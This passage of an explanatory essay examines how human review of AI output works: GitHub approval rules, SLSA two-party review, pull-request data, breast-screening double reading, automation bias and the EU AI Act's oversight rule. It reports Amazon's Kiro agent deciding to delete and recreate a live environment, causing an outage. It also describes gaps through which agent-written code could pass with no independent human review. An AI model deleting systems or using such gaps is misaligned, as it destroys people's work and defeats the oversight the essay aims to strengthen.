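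If the branch has a rule requiring review, a reviewer can also block the merge by requesting changes. The block lasts until that reviewer approves or someone dismisses the review. Without such a rule, a request for changes is "purely informational", according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. Jarmak calls this kind of review advisory because it can record a rejection without stopping the change.

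GitHub has an optional setting that serves the same purpose as the digest in the backup contract. It records the diff when someone approves it. If the diff later changes, GitHub cancels the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. Without this setting, a developer could get approval for a ten-line change, ask an agent to tidy it up, and merge the resulting 300 lines under the old approval. A milder option keeps earlier approvals but requires someone other than the person who made the latest change to approve it. GitHub considers cancellation safer for teams that worry about someone slipping new content into approved work. Neither option sets a time limit on approvals, so the 14-day expiry in the backup contract would need a separate control.

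By default, the restrictions do not apply to administrators, though an organisation can include them. A team can also require automated checks, such as tests, but a test that never ran can satisfy the rule because GitHub accepts a status of "skipped" or "neutral" as well as "successful".

### Naming owners in a file

A CODEOWNERS file lists which people or teams are responsible for which files. When someone opens a pull request that touches those files, GitHub asks the owners to review it, and an administrator can make an owner's approval compulsory. For the shop, the line might read:

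`/backups/ @platform-head @recovery-engineer`

GitHub's *About code owners* states that approval from either person is enough, though this line seems to require both. Putting the names on separate lines would remove the platform head as an owner, because GitHub applies only the last line that matches. Requiring two approvals helps, but only one has to come from a listed owner, and anyone with write access can give the other. The backup contract needs the owner and the expert to accept separately, which a CODEOWNERS file alone can't express.

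Problems with the CODEOWNERS file can also leave code without an owner who must approve changes. GitHub skips any line with a syntax error, assigns no owner if the named person lacks write access, and ignores the whole file if it exceeds 3 MB. Anyone who can change the file can change who must approve later pull requests, so GitHub recommends giving the file its own owner. Editing the file in a pull request does not change who must approve that pull request, because GitHub uses the version on the branch it would merge into.

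### Counting the people

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and clicks "approve". The record lists an author and a reviewer, but the only person who has looked at the code is the developer who requested it. The developer has moved from author to reviewer, and no other person has become the author. A human author would at least have thought about each line before the reviewer saw it.

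GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. When GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, writes a pull request, the requester's approval doesn't count towards the required number either, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so someone else has to approve. GitHub also prevents the agent from approving or merging its own pull requests, and lists the requester as co-author of the agent's commits (saved sets of edits), so the record shows who started the work.

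The rule matters only where the repository, the store that holds a project's code, requires approvals. It also does not ensure that the requester has read the code. Copilot can run on a schedule, for example, without anyone starting each task. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to whoever created the schedule and bars that person from approving them. This is a sensible precaution, but the creator may not know that a particular pull request exists, in which case the reviewer is the first person to see the code.

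An agent on a developer's own computer usually works through the developer's account, so the rule that authors cannot approve their own pull requests applies. A company that gives another vendor's agent a separate account should test whether the person who requested a change can approve it, because the rule covers the author on record, which would be the agent.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for protecting software against tampering, has a stricter way of counting. The highest of the four levels in its *Source* requirements requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. A trusted person is a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final revision, so any edit made during the review needs review too.

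The table applies both sets of rules to a repository that requires one approval.

| Who wrote and approved the change | GitHub's required approval | SLSA two-party review |
|---|---|---|
| A developer writes it and a colleague approves | Met | Met |
| A developer uploads an agent's code under their own name and a colleague approves | Met | Met, although the developer may not have read the code |
| Copilot opens the pull request and the requester approves | Not met | Not met |
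| Copilot opens it and one colleague approves | Met | Not met, unless the requester reviews it as well |
| Copilot opens it, and the requester and a colleague both approve | Met, through the colleague | Met |

The fourth row shows a gap between GitHub and SLSA. GitHub counts one approval from someone other than the requester. SLSA counts people who agreed to the code, and asking for a feature is not the same as agreeing to the code that arrives. A team that wants its agent-written pull requests to meet SLSA's top level should therefore require two human approvals.

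SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from the rule. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside software that a project relies on, and bots that move code between repositories. Extending the exemption to a general coding agent would defeat the rule's purpose, because the rule is meant to prevent unilateral changes and an agent writes whatever one person asks it to. Even when a team meets the rule, the two people may share a manager and a deadline, so the rule secures much less independence than NASA requires of its verifiers.

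### When the approval comes from Copilot

Software could approve pull requests on GitHub before coding agents became common. GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop developers from using GitHub Actions, its system for running automated tasks, to approve changes that no other user had reviewed. It left such approvals allowed by default to avoid breaking existing projects.

Since 1 September 2026, an organisation can choose to count an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, towards the number a pull request requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, GitHub, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's.

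A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. Neither announcement mentions an exception that stops Copilot's approval from counting on its own code. If there is none, then in a repository that requires one approval, the requester could merge a change that Copilot both wrote and approved. No other person would have reviewed the change, even though the requester's own approval would not have counted.

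Copilot's approval would also add little new information in that case. By default, the agent already asks Copilot code review to check its changes and tries to fix any problems the review finds before finishing. A second pass by the same reviewer is likely to miss what the first one missed. Restricting Copilot's approvals to files where a mistake would do little harm, such as documentation, would fit GitHub's controls better than allowing them everywhere.

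### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how AI output affects review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

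It reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The "before" figures in the table are approximate levels from before the change took hold.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment in a human review | 39% | 21% |
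| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using the tools and output was rising across the company. He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same month and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI at April 2026 levels of use, though some of their other methods gave smaller effects. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the total number grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

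People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, roughly nine times as many went without human review. Among those that a person did review, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

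These figures include both automatic approvals and silent approvals by people. Late in the period, the company chose to start sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, with no claim that a person had checked the code. A silent approval, however, carries a person's name. The data don't show whether that reviewer read everything and found nothing to add or signed off without reviewing the code, perhaps because of approval fatigue.

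Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They were no less likely to get a human review, so the drop in coverage affected both AI-authored code and other code.

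### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. It should have risen if less human review had let many more obvious faults through. In the week or two after an AI-authored pull request, its developer was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

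The fall in the share of pull requests reverted does not show that the missing human reviews were useless. Automated review expanded while human review shrank, and may have caught the same faults. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times at the April 2026 level of AI use, and their share fell only because pull requests rose faster, about 1.8 times. The customers of a company with more faults in total may not care that the rate per change is lower.

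In the study, AI-authored pull requests were about seven percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier work. This does not mean that developers undid AI's work less often.

More importantly, a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides that undoing that change is the best fix. Developers often fix faults with new code instead. A security hole can go unnoticed for a year, and code that is needlessly hard to understand may never be reverted. The shop's 30-day retention setting would have looked like a success on this measure until somebody needed an older copy.

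Review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code, which counting reverts doesn't measure. If one person asks for a change, an agent writes it and another agent reviews it, the company may have working software that none of its engineers can explain. He and colleagues had no data on incidents or maintainability, so they could not rule out such problems.

### Agent-written pull requests elsewhere

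One company with unlimited AI budgets may be unusual, but several studies of public code also find limited human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for pull requests with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower.

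That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for it. In early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests, the review rate for the heavily automated contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators" was about 50%, already lower than for others. It fell below 30% as they automated. An average across all AI-written code does not show this concentration, so a team would do better to look at its own most prolific users of agents.

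In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied, 67.5% of the pull requests that people produced with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most of the pull requests made with AI closed without any explicit review. When contributors used AI, reviewers approved work from those with little ownership faster, and with less scrutiny, than work from core members. The pattern was the reverse for human-only pull requests. The study does not establish why. Newcomers may use AI for small, safe changes that need little discussion, or tidy AI-written code may make reviewers less wary of an unfamiliar author.

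Studies disagree about whether AI code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. At their own company, He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, though AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments. Acceptance rates vary too. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's but accepted them less often. At the company, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others. An employee's pull request usually reflects work that the company wants, whereas an open-source project also receives changes that nobody asked for, so it would be surprising if acceptance rates were the same in both settings.

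Counting comments can overstate how much human review a pull request received. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes research in which people's involvement in AI-written pull requests often consisted of steering the agent, not independently reviewing its code. A comment such as "now add a test" shows that a person was present, but not that they checked what the agent had already written.

### The outage at Amazon

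In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost access to a tool for tracking their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported the cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees also described a second incident involving an AI tool.

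Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A later Financial Times story, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reported Amazon's statement that the second incident had not affected any customer-facing AWS service.

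The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer involved was using a role with broader permissions than expected. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro carried out the deletion, but argues that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have done the same with those permissions. The permissions did allow that, but Amazon's argument leaves out who chose to delete the environment. An engineer working by hand would have to think of deleting a live system, while an agent may come up with that option by itself and act on it within seconds.

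Neither account establishes whether the engineer saw and approved the deletion. Kiro may have displayed the command and the engineer may have approved it without review. Or the engineer may have switched off the prompts or approved a broad class of actions in advance, in which case nobody decided whether to make this particular deletion. A better prompt could help only in the first case, because in the second the engineer would never see it.

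AWS told the Financial Times, in a response quoted by The Stack, that it had since moved to ensure "mandatory peer review for production access". Protected branches can't replace this review, because they only control what enters the code, and an agent with credentials for a live system can delete that system without opening a pull request. Requiring a second person's review before anyone gets such access adds a check before they can do something irreversible. AWS did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers agents as well as engineers.

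Some accounts go further and say Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. This is unconfirmed, and it differs from the peer review that AWS described. Such a rule would bring more expertise to each review, but it would also give more work to the people with the least time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered about nine in ten pull requests by the end of the study. A rule based on what a change can damage would be easier for senior staff to keep up with, and would also cover dangerous changes written by hand.

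### The limits of the record

When properly configured, GitHub can show which account approved which diff, refuse to merge a different one, and prevent the author of a pull request from approving it. For Copilot's work, it also signs each commit and links it to a log of the agent's session. The signature is evidence that Copilot made the commit and that nobody altered it afterwards. The "Verified" label that GitHub displays beside the commit does not indicate whether the code is correct.

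None of this proves that the reviewer read the code. In an ordinary case Jarmak describes, the tests pass and a reviewer examines a compact diff, but the record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. The platform also identifies only the account, not the person using it. An agent with a developer's credentials and permission to approve could approve a pull request in the developer's name.

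Stricter settings can make the record less informative. If a team requires two approvals but gives nobody more time, the easiest way to comply is to add a second approval without a second review. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review depth as well as output, decide in advance which pull requests can go ahead without human review, and track the code that people no longer examine. A company that follows this advice would label a low-risk change "automated review only" instead of collecting a silent approval for it, and could use the time saved to review changes like the retention setting.

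## Second readers in breast screening and the EU two-person rule

Breast screening offers better evidence of how much a second approval adds than GitHub, which can require two approvals for a pull request but can't measure the second one's effect. Many European screening programmes have two people read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and later learn which women had cancer. Researchers have compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not, and have tested what happens when an AI system's assessment comes first.

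### How two people read one mammogram

Most readers are radiologists, doctors who specialise in interpreting medical images. Each reader decides whether to recall a woman for more tests or let her wait for her next routine screening. If the two disagree, a third reader or a small group usually makes the final decision, a step called arbitration.

A second reader who can't see the first reader's decision is "blinded", and programmes differ on whether to require this. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme that requires two independent readings of each mammogram. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second reader normally sees the first reader's assessment. Screening software in England can replace the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", but the second reader can change that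 setting. European guidelines used to recommend blinding and now make no recommendation.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measures what the second reader adds, using 99,013 screenings in which neither reader saw the other's decision. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. The other 530 women went through extra tests that found no cancer. The second readers' additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis less often than the first readers' recalls (13% against 21%).

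Some of this independence disappears when the second reader can see the first decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records of 1.1 million women from 43 English centres. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they could see the decision. Second readers seem to have copied some decisions to recall, but seeing that the first reader had found nothing wrong did not make them recall fewer women.

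If the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the two agree and the case usually skips arbitration, which might have cancelled the recall. With blinded second readers, 22.1% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 20.6% without blinding, and cancer detection rates were about the same. However, first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. First readers decide first, so they can't have been reacting to the second reader's decision, and the centres must have differed in other ways too.

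Dutch research cited by Cooper and colleagues found a larger effect in a programme without arbitration. Blinded double reading caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded reading, though blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 examinations in Scotland, where second readers start blinded to the first reader's decision but can choose to see it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The data came from only 11 readers and did not show who had looked, and there was no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected. Even so, the finding is a reason to be wary of an approval gate where a junior reviewer sees a senior colleague's acceptance before deciding.

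### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of errors, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets through is

*joint miss rate = m² + r × m(1 − m)*

The first term is the share of errors that two independent reviewers would both miss. The second is the additional share they both miss because they tend to miss the same errors. To derive the second term, we score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, so each reviewer's score has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). Multiplying this by the correlation gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds *m*².

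With *m* at 20%, the first reviewer misses 200 of every 1,000 errors. The value of the second reviewer then depends entirely on the correlation:

| Correlation *r* | Share of errors that both miss | How many of the first reviewer's 200 misses the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 160 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 80 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer working alone is as good as before, but the pair lets through three times as many errors.

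Reviewers can make the same mistakes without communicating. Suppose half of all errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 35%. Each reviewer still misses 20% on average, but both miss 6.25% of errors instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent, a correlation of about 0.14. This happens because the hard errors are more likely to get past both reviewers. Blinding can remove the correlation that comes from copying, but the correlation that comes from shared difficulty remains unless the second reviewer uses a different method or different evidence. The recovery engineer in the backup example does this by searching the restore log herself.

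In breast screening, both readers seem to miss some of the same visible cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that about 20–30% of interval cancers have highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. These figures come from reviewing old images, and the signs are easier to spot when the reader knows that a cancer developed.

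The formula also assumes that each reviewer stays equally careful after the other joins. If both relax because someone else will check, and each misses 35% of errors, the pair lets about 12% through even if they are fully independent. That is as bad as the correlated pair in the table, so an organisation that adds a second reviewer should check whether the first now misses more errors.

Finally, the formula covers missed errors but not false alarms. If either reviewer can stop a proposal, two reviewers will also stop more good ones, as the 530 women recalled without cancer illustrate. Arbitration limits these false alarms, but it can overrule the reviewer who was right.

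### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

An AI's opinion can make every reader who sees it err in the same direction. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated the images on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each image they received a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI system.

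The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes a group of ten AI suggestions followed by a group of 40. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
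|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

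Some of the false suggestions were too high, and inexperienced readers followed these more than the other groups did. In practice, following one could send a healthy woman for unnecessary tests rather than cause a missed cancer. Part of the gap could also be due to the images themselves, if the researchers happened to attach the wrong suggestions to harder ones.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* cautions against applying the percentages directly to clinics, because the AI was simulated. Wrong suggestions were also common, at 30% of the main set. A real system that made fewer mistakes would mislead readers less often, but readers might also trust it more and be less ready for each mistake. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

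A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) in brain scans from 20 cases, both with and without AI. On the cases where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

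This supports the finding that a false AI alarm sways less experienced readers. It is less clear how far experience protects readers. Very experienced readers resisted false alarms in the aneurysm study, but wrong ratings misled those in the mammography study. The two tasks differ, and both studies included only a few very experienced readers. An organisation would be unwise to assume that wrong AI output cannot mislead its senior staff.

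Dratsch suggested several remedies in the press release, including showing users the AI's confidence level, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The experiment tested none of these.

### The MASAI trial

The first randomised trial of AI in actual screening had much better results. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading without AI. The women had mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the researchers followed them for two years to find interval cancers.

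The AI system, Transpara, scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. The score affected the reading in three ways:

- Number of readers: one radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7% of the total.
- Expectations: the radiologists could see the score from the start, both in their list of cases and beside the image.
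- Attention: for scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The software hid these marks at first, and the researchers told radiologists to turn them on at the end of the reading.

In MASAI, a radiologist always decided on recall. In both groups, when there were two readers, the second could see the first one's assessment. The trial therefore compared AI-supported screening with Skåne's unblinded double reading, and it does not show how AI-supported screening would compare with two blinded readers.

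The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
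| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

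AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The fewer readings alone would help programmes that are short of radiologists.

The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The trial's main goal was to show that the AI approach did not raise their rate by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met that goal. But the difference, 82 cases with AI against 93 without, is too small to establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline about "fewer missed cancer cases" matches the counts but overstates the statistical evidence.

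Screening also found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them could lead to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues find it reassuring that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. That is encouraging, but later screening rounds would better show how much the earlier detection helped.

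### A better system with readers who are still swayed

The results of MASAI and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues are compatible because the two studies measure different things. MASAI compares the results of two whole screening systems, in which the AI's score was usually a useful guide, while the experiment examines what readers do when the AI is wrong.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer, and readers without AI find 750 of the cancers. An AI correctly highlights 900 of the cancers, which raises the share of these that readers find from 75% to 85%, or from 675 to 765. It gives the other 100 a reassuring score, which lowers the share that readers find from 75% to 35%. Readers now find 800 cancers in total, 50 more than before, even though they find 40 fewer of those the AI missed.

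Hernström and colleagues wanted the MASAI scores to create a "beneficial bias", making readers less suspicious of low-risk images and more suspicious of high-risk ones. This should help on average if the scores are good. It should do the most harm when a woman with cancer gets a low score, because she then has one reader instead of two, and that reader expects to find nothing.

In earlier research cited by Lång and colleagues, the same version of the AI gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. The cancers with lower scores would have gone to a single reader in MASAI.

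The AI group had 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the other group. A difference that small could easily be chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI gives lobular cancers lower scores, but an earlier study did not support that explanation. A programme should still look at results by type of cancer, because the total can improve while results for one type get worse.

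MASAI also provides evidence that its radiologists did not simply obey the AI. The researchers told them to recall women whose images scored in roughly the top 1%, except when the finding was an obvious false positive, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. They were evidently willing to dismiss alarms, but this does not show how they responded when the AI gave a cancer a low score. When a reader agrees with a low score, the ordinary record does not show whether they examined the images carefully or only glanced at them.

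Cancer detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the system and come to trust it more. Greater trust would help when the AI is right, but it could make readers more likely to accept its mistakes. A programme that relies on human readers to catch those mistakes needs to test for this directly, for example by tracking cancers to which the AI gave low scores.

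### Recording a first judgement

To find out whether an AI changed a reviewer's mind, an organisation has to know what the reviewer thought beforehand. The simplest rule is to record the reviewer's own judgement before showing them the AI's. The software timestamps this first judgement, then lets the reviewer change it and explain why, and keeps both versions on record.

The rule should also improve the first judgement. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. The cognitive forcing experiment Jarmak describes also supports this.

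MASAI only partly followed the rule, because it hid the AI's marks at first but showed its score throughout. Hiding the score would not have been enough, because the trial kept separate lists for single and double reading. A radiologist who opened a case from the single-reading list knew that the AI had not rated it as high risk. A programme that wants a first reading uninfluenced by the AI would need to mix the two groups and decide on a second reader only after the first reading.

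Some screening studies have hidden the AI's result from radiologists during the initial reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one of them, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Hiding the result meant that a low score could not lead either radiologist to dismiss a suspicious finding during that reading.

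The results do not show which arrangement is best. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, in which screening with AI found 4–5% more cancers than double reading without it. They suggest that MASAI's larger increase might come from its different software or from giving radiologists the AI's information as they read. If the second explanation is right, hiding the AI's opinion would lead radiologists to find fewer cancers. Neither MASAI nor the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared different viewing orders, so support for the rule comes mainly from other research and from what the records make possible.

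The purpose of the review should therefore decide whether reviewers see the AI's output before or after making their own judgement. If the aim is to find as many cancers as possible with limited staff, and the programme follows up its results, showing a well-tested AI score early may be sensible. But if the reviewer is there to catch the AI's mistakes, as at most approval gates, they should make a first judgement before seeing its answer.

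A reviewer has to see an AI-generated proposal at some point, but they can often answer the underlying question first. The recovery engineer could search the restore log and write down how many days of backups the shop needs before she learns that the agent proposed 30. In code review, a team could hide the AI reviewer's verdict and any earlier approvals until the next reviewer has submitted their own findings.

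Recording each reviewer's answer before and after they see the AI's opinion also lets an organisation measure what the AI contributes. Suppose reviewers assess 200 proposals for which the organisation later learns the right answer. After seeing the AI's opinion, they correct 30 wrong judgements but abandon eight right ones. The AI helped on balance, and the eight cases show where it misleads people. With only the final answers, the organisation could not have identified either kind of change.

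Recording a first judgement takes time, and a hurried reviewer may enter anything to unlock the next screen. A first judgement is useful only if it requires some work, such as marking a location on the image or naming the oldest backup anyone has needed.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for high-risk AI systems. The company that develops a system must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

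- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Act names automation bias, the problem that Dratsch and colleagues measured, but the remedy it requires is awareness. It does not specify whether people should see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. Awareness alone is probably too weak, since even training only partly reduced the bias in the research Green reviewed. Mitchell and colleagues object more generally that oversight rules list what overseers must do but contain little about whether they can realistically do it for each decision.

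Article 14 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from features such as their faces, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport.

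The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The other oversight requirements still apply. But the exception can remove the second check where a mistake would do the most damage, since a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

None of this was in force on 2 August 2026, when the rules for high-risk systems were due to begin. An amending law that took effect on 27 July had postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements for the uses listed in the Act, including remote biometric identification, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028.

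### Does "separately" mean independently?

In breast screening, a second reader gives a cancer another chance of detection. Under the EU two-person rule, the second person is there to stop a false face match, since both people must confirm a match before anyone can act on it. The formula still applies if *m* is the share of false matches that each person accepts. If that share is 20%, the pair accepts 4% of false matches when their mistakes are unrelated and 12% when the correlation is 0.5.

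Imagine that a stadium uses face recognition to find people it has banned. The system flags a visitor and displays his photograph beside one of a banned person, with a similarity score of 94%. An operator looks at both photographs and confirms the match. A supervisor then opens the same screen, sees the score and the operator's confirmation, and also confirms the match.

On a lenient reading, this meets the rule, because two competent people each checked the match and neither signed for the other. On a stricter reading, the supervisor's check was not separate, because it may have relied on the operator's. The Act doesn't define "separately", but Recital 73, part of its explanatory text, favours the lenient reading. It allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to operate the system. It also states that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and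 that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

Article 12 requires those logs to identify the people who verified the match, but not to show what each person saw, in what order, or what they thought before seeing the score. An inspector could therefore establish that two people confirmed the match without being able to tell whether they judged it independently.

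The word "separately" rules out one person clicking twice or two people giving a joint answer. But it does not clearly prevent the second person from seeing the first decision, and Article 14 does not require either person to judge the photographs before seeing the system's score. The two people may also share a manager, as in SLSA's two-party review.

Separating the two reviewers better would not make up for poor judgement. In Green's example from London, police judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. If each of two people accepts 60% of false matches, both will accept the same false match 36% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, and 48% of the time when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The Act's requirement for competence and training therefore matters as much as its requirement for two people.

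The stadium could go beyond the minimum with a few changes to its software. The software could show each person the two photographs without the score, hide the operator's answer from the supervisor, and save both judgements before revealing anything else. It could also insert known false matches from time to time and count how many each person accepts and how many both accept. From these counts the stadium could make its own estimates of *m* and *r*, which it could not get from a log of names and confirmations.

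## Expert review of mathematics and research produced by AI

Someone who reviews a new theorem has no known answer to check their judgement against, whereas stadium operators can be tested with known false matches, and the people running a screening programme later learn which women had cancer. If no expert notices a mistake in the proof, it may stay hidden until another mathematician tries to build on the result.

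On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 manuscripts of new mathematics, nearly all of it produced by an unreleased model. This left mathematicians with hundreds of these reviews to do at once.

### The 722 manuscripts

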